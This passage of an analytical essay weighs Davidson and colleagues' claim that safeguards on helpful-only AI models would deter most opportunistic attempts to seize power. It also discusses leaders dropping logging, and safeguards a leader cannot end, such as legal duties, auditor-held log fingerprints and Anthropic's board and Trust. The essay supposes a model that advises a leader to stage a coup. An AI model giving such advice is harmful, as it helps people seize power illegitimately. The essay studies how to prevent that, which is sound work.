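Davidson and colleagues also argue that many would-be abusers are opportunists. In one example, a leader thinks of a coup only after asking a very capable helpful-only model how to achieve some other aim and being advised to seize power. A leader who couldn't use the model freely might never have the idea. They suggest that safeguards might therefore prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could remove them.

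That is plausible, but they don't estimate how many leaders would try to seize power, and nobody knows what share would be opportunists. If two-thirds were opportunists, and safeguards stopped 80% of them but none of the others, the safeguards would prevent just over half of all attempts. The argument also assumes that the safeguards are still in place when a leader is tempted. A chief executive with no thought of a coup might drop logging one year because it slowed research, then decide the next year to use the unlogged model to seize power. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards to burden companies as little as possible, so that leaders have fewer honest reasons to remove them.

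The safeguards most likely to survive a determined leader are those the leader cannot end, such as a legal duty or an auditor's own copy of the log fingerprints. Few of the safeguards in use by December 2026 were of this kind. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, after consulting the Trust, but the policy is voluntary. Under the policy, a board member can receive complaints about the officer who runs it, but there is no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.
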